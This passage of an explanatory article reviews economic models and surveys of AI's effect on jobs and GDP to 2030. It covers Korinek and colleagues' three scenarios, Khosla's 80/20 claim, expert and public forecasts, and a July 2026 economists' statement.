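Multiplying reach by adoption gives the share of all work done with AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate this share at 1.4% (0.14 × 0.10) for mid-2026, taking reach from observed exposure. They then assume three sets of values for 2030.

| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
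|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI (reach × adoption) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saved per instance | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of a job search in the other group | 17% | 8% | 4% |

The three values for reach span the range of the 2023 exposure ratings. Choosing a scenario therefore partly means deciding how to count tool-dependent tasks, and the ratings don't provide a basis for that decision.

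The last row is based on job moves between 2010 and 2019, when 19% of unemployed people from cognitive occupations who found work found it in the other group, and 11% moved in the opposite direction. Korinek and colleagues infer that an hour spent looking for work in the other group is about 17% as effective as an hour spent looking in one's own. They lower the figure in the harsher scenarios because many displaced people would be searching at once for jobs that employers hadn't created yet. Among unemployed people who found work, 10% of managers and professionals left cognitive occupations, compared with 28% of sales and office workers.

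### Three scenarios for 2030

The table gives the results at the start of 2030. "No AI" is the path that the economy would have followed without the technology.

| Result | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
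| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The labour share starts at a conventional 60%. The 49.6% given earlier for 2026 is lower because it counts only employees' pay and benefits.

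In the extreme scenario, people use AI for almost half of cognitive work (0.30 ÷ 0.624 = 48%), but cognitive employment falls by only about a fifth. Suppose all American work consists of 100 equal units, 62.4 of them cognitive. AI does 27 of the cognitive units outright and helps with three more, which then need about as much labour as two. People therefore do 28 fewer units, leaving 72, of which 34.4 are cognitive. Demand rises for everything people still do because the economy is richer, so once workers have changed jobs, the same number of them are spread evenly over the 72 units. The share doing cognitive work drops from 62.4% to 48% (34.4 ÷ 72), a fall of 23%, which is close to the 21.5% in the table.

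More generally, if *x* is the share of all work that AI takes off people's hands, after subtracting new tasks, the share of workers left in cognitive jobs is

(0.624 − *x*) / (1 − *x*).

In the modest scenario, *x* is 1.3% and cognitive employment falls by about 1% in the long run. In the substantial scenario, *x* is 7.4% and the long-run fall is about 5%.

The share of work done with AI is a better guide to output than to jobs. By Hulten's theorem, the productivity gain in the substantial scenario is about 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3%. Here 0.6 is labour's share of income, 0.12 is the share of work done with AI, and 0.45 is the 36% saving on a logarithmic scale. GDP rises by more because firms also invest in more equipment. The calculation doesn't include the automation share or the number of new tasks, though they largely determine how many workers have to move.

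In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but workers as a group earn almost the same total income because their share of GDP is 45% instead of 60%. Pay shifts from cognitive workers to electricians, carers and others whose work has become scarce. Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping cognitive workers' total income at its no-AI level would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined.

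The job figures also depend on how quickly pay adjusts. Korinek and colleagues assume that cognitive wages close half of the gap to their market level each year. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted at once, cognitive employment would fall by only 1.3%, but cognitive pay would be 42% below its no-AI level. If closing half the gap took about seven years, cognitive employment would fall by 28.5% and pay would be 2.8% above its no-AI level. The average wage could be anywhere from 9% below to 30% above its no-AI level, depending on how easily firms can add computers and other capital.

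Nobody can yet tell from employment data which scenario is closest. The three start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. Unemployment in November 2026 was 4.0%, higher than the modest scenario's rate for 2030, so ordinary fluctuations would make that scenario undetectable. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports that Korinek expects it to become clear over the next year or two how quickly capabilities, adoption and gains are rising.

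### The 80/20 claim in the same model

Khosla's 2024 claim implies that AI will be able to do at least 64% of all work. The model can't represent that because it doesn't include robots, so reach can't exceed the 62.4% of work that is cognitive. If the 80% applies only to cognitive work, reach is 0.8 × 0.624, or 50%, the same as in the extreme scenario. The claim doesn't specify the model's other inputs.

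- **Adoption:** The claim gives no share of work that AI will actually do by any date.
- **Gain:** An AI that costs 90% as much as a worker and one that costs 1% as much could both do 80% of the work, but the first would add much less to output.
- **Automation share:** "Do 80% of the work" suggests nearly complete automation, but Khosla also expects AI to assist workers at first.
- **New tasks:** He predicts new kinds of jobs but doesn't estimate how many.
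- **Ease of switching:** He doubts that retraining will help much, which suggests a low value.

He also gives no figures for how fast wages or investment would adjust. The next table applies the formula above to a reach of 50%. The rows vary adoption, and the columns use each scenario's gain, automation share and new tasks. Each figure is the fall in cognitive employment once displaced workers have moved to other occupations.

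| Adoption | Other inputs modest | Other inputs substantial | Other inputs extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2% | −4% | −6% |
| 40% | −4% | −8% | −14% |
| 60% | −6% | −14% | −23% |
| 100% | −11% | −27% | −53% |

The US has about 102 million cognitive jobs, and the same claim about capability is compatible with losing anywhere from 2 million to 54 million of them. Adoption matters most. Raising it from 20% to 100% makes the loss six to eight times as large, while changing the other inputs from their modest values to their extreme ones makes it three to five times as large. Even the largest of these losses is well short of the 82 million jobs that would disappear if automating 80% of the work eliminated 80% of the jobs.

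### What the model leaves out

That comparison makes the model look better than it should, because the model can't produce permanent joblessness. It assumes that unemployment eventually returns to 3.8%, so every displaced accountant finds other work. It estimates how many people must change occupation and how long they are out of work in between. It therefore can't be used as evidence against the view that there will be no other work to find.

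The assumption is most doubtful for the 80/20 claim, which covers cooking, building and driving as well as office work. In the model, displaced office workers move into jobs that AI doesn't touch. If robots were doing most of the work in those jobs too, there would be few jobs left to move into. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid progress in robotics.

The model also omits the danger Falk and Tsoukalas describe, that spending could fall if many people lost their incomes at once. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that GDP in the model depends only on what the economy can supply, not on whether anyone can afford to buy it. The model leaves out recessions, financial crises and government policy. Displaced workers in the model immediately earn the going wage in their new occupation,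 although Korinek and colleagues cite research in which displaced people who found new jobs earned 10–20% less than before. These omissions make the scenarios look better for workers than they otherwise would.

Some omissions have the opposite effect. Anthropic, which published the model, lists criticisms from economists who read a draft, including Acemoglu, Autor and Restrepo, but doesn't say who made each one. Several wanted it to be clearer that the model leaves out the demand created by building data centres. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink and thought they might grow instead.

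They also disagreed about the range of scenarios. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Ben Moll, who commented on the draft, has since joined Alex Imas in arguing against forecasts of double-digit growth in the next decade. Nolan reports that Moll thinks such growth would require, among other conditions, that automation spread far faster than it ever has, that people keep buying whatever AI makes cheap, and that AI improve itself through automated research. Moll suspects that people in the AI industry extrapolate from their own part of the economy.

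Anthropic sells AI, so a model in which AI raises GDP in every scenario suits its interests. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise GDP by 1.1–1.6% over ten years, and the modest scenario reaches the top of that range by 2030, so a sceptic could fairly complain that the lowest scenario isn't low. But the equations and inputs are public, the extreme scenario is unlikely to make AI appeal to office workers, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

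### What Americans expect

A fourth set of inputs comes from an August 2026 survey in which Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults when AI would do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. About 24% thought it could already build and maintain a working software product. 52% expected AI to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030, and 39% expected it to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by then. Another 40% said it never would.

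The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030. Korinek and colleagues convert this to 71% of cognitive work, or a reach of 44% of all work. In the median answers to the other questions, people would use AI for 40% of what it can do, it would cut the time for a suitable task by about a third, and about half of its use would be automation. Respondents thought a displaced worker would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three months for an ordinary job search.

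Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was a 4.2% fall in cognitive employment and a 4.6% unemployment rate, close to the substantial scenario. A quarter of respondents gave answers that imply a fall of 9% or more. These figures come from the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. They are the model's results, not the public's own forecasts, since nobody asked respondents about GDP or unemployment.

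The 71% from the list of tasks deserves little confidence because each of the eight tasks counts for about 12% of cognitive work, so winning a Nobel Prize counts for as much as writing routine emails. The survey also asked employed people what share of their own working hours would go to tasks that AI could do about as well as they could by 2030. The median answer among cognitive workers was 27%. With adoption at 40%, people would use AI for about 7% of all work in 2030 if the 27% is right, and about 18% if the 71% is right. People know their own jobs better than anyone else's, which favours the lower figure, but they may be reluctant to admit that a machine could do what they do.

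### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people to forecast the economy directly. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average to complete.

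They described three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks, both cognitive and physical, including everything that freelance programmers, paralegals, customer service agents and clerks do, and is as cheap and reliable as they are. This scenario is at least as strong as the 80/20 claim. On average, economists gave it a 14% chance, the moderate scenario 47% and the slow one 39%.

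When asked to assume the rapid scenario, the median economist still expected GDP to grow by only 3.3% a year up to 2030. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario averages about 7.6% over the same five years, and their substantial scenario about 3.6%. The economists thus expected AI that surpasses people at most things to have about the same effect on growth as AI that people use for 12% of work has in the substantial scenario. Their written explanations mostly cited slow adoption, with electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents.

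Their forecasts for jobs were similarly restrained. In January 2025, 62.6% of American adults had a job or were looking for one. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected this share to fall to 59.3% by 2030 and 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute a little over half of the fall by 2050 to AI, or about 10 million people missing from the workforce, and the rest to ageing and other trends. They call these 10 million "lost jobs", but the workforce includes people looking for work, so the figure would leave out anyone who had lost a job to AI and was still looking for another.

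The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full ranges for 2050 under rapid progress, the share of adults in the workforce ran from about 45% to 65%, and the lower end would mean tens of millions fewer workers. Experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. If that is right, agreeing on the 80% figure would still leave them disagreeing about most of the consequences.

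The sample is small and self-selected. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and the economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers to correct for this made little difference.

A separate panel forecast something closer to Khosla's claim about cognitive work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a top professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' answers together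 imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, while Khosla expects AI to do 80% of any valuable job by about 2030.

The experts' record gives some reason to think those dates are too late. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. But AI improves fastest at software, so even if the experts underestimated progress there, they may not have underestimated it for every office job.

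### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

Forecasts like these can shift by decades when the question changes slightly. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when all *occupations* would be fully automatable, which they defined in almost the same words, and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2116.

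The two dates are 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The dates should be close, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated.

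When people think about particular jobs, they may remember parts of the work that a word like "task" leaves out. That would also fit the American survey, in which people expected AI to do far more of a list of tasks than of their own work. If so, people will tend to predict more automation when asked about "work" in general than when asked about jobs, and Khosla's move from "80% of the work in 80% of jobs" to "80% of all jobs" is a much larger step than it sounds.

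The forecast date also depends on how the question is asked. Respondents asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave a date 17 years away. Others were asked for the chance by fixed years, and their answers implied a date 34 years away. The forecasts are also unstable over time. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier.

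Forecast percentages can be misinterpreted. Comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its expert panel, describe a correction to the institute's report, which had put the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 23%. The figure was actually the share of the panel that the average expert expected to choose the rapid scenario as the best match. If every expert were certain of moderate progress but expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, the figure would still be 23%, even though no expert thought rapid progress likely.

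### The economists' statement

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a short public statement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists its organisers as Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Tom Cunningham of METR, and Korinek, who is on leave at Anthropic. Two days later the statement had nearly 2,000 signatures, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

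Lichtenberg (2026) reproduces the statement's three points in *We are driving in the fog*. AI *may* become radically more powerful within ten years. This *could* transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks that include large-scale job displacement. Economists, governments and technology leaders should therefore act now to understand the change and steer it towards complementing people. The statement contains no estimate of how much work AI will do or how many jobs will be lost.

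Cunningham said of the prospects that "we are driving in the fog", though Lichtenberg's article attributes the remark to Korinek. Such wide uncertainty may explain why people who disagree so much could sign the same text. The signers include Acemoglu, who two years earlier had estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over a decade, and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic.
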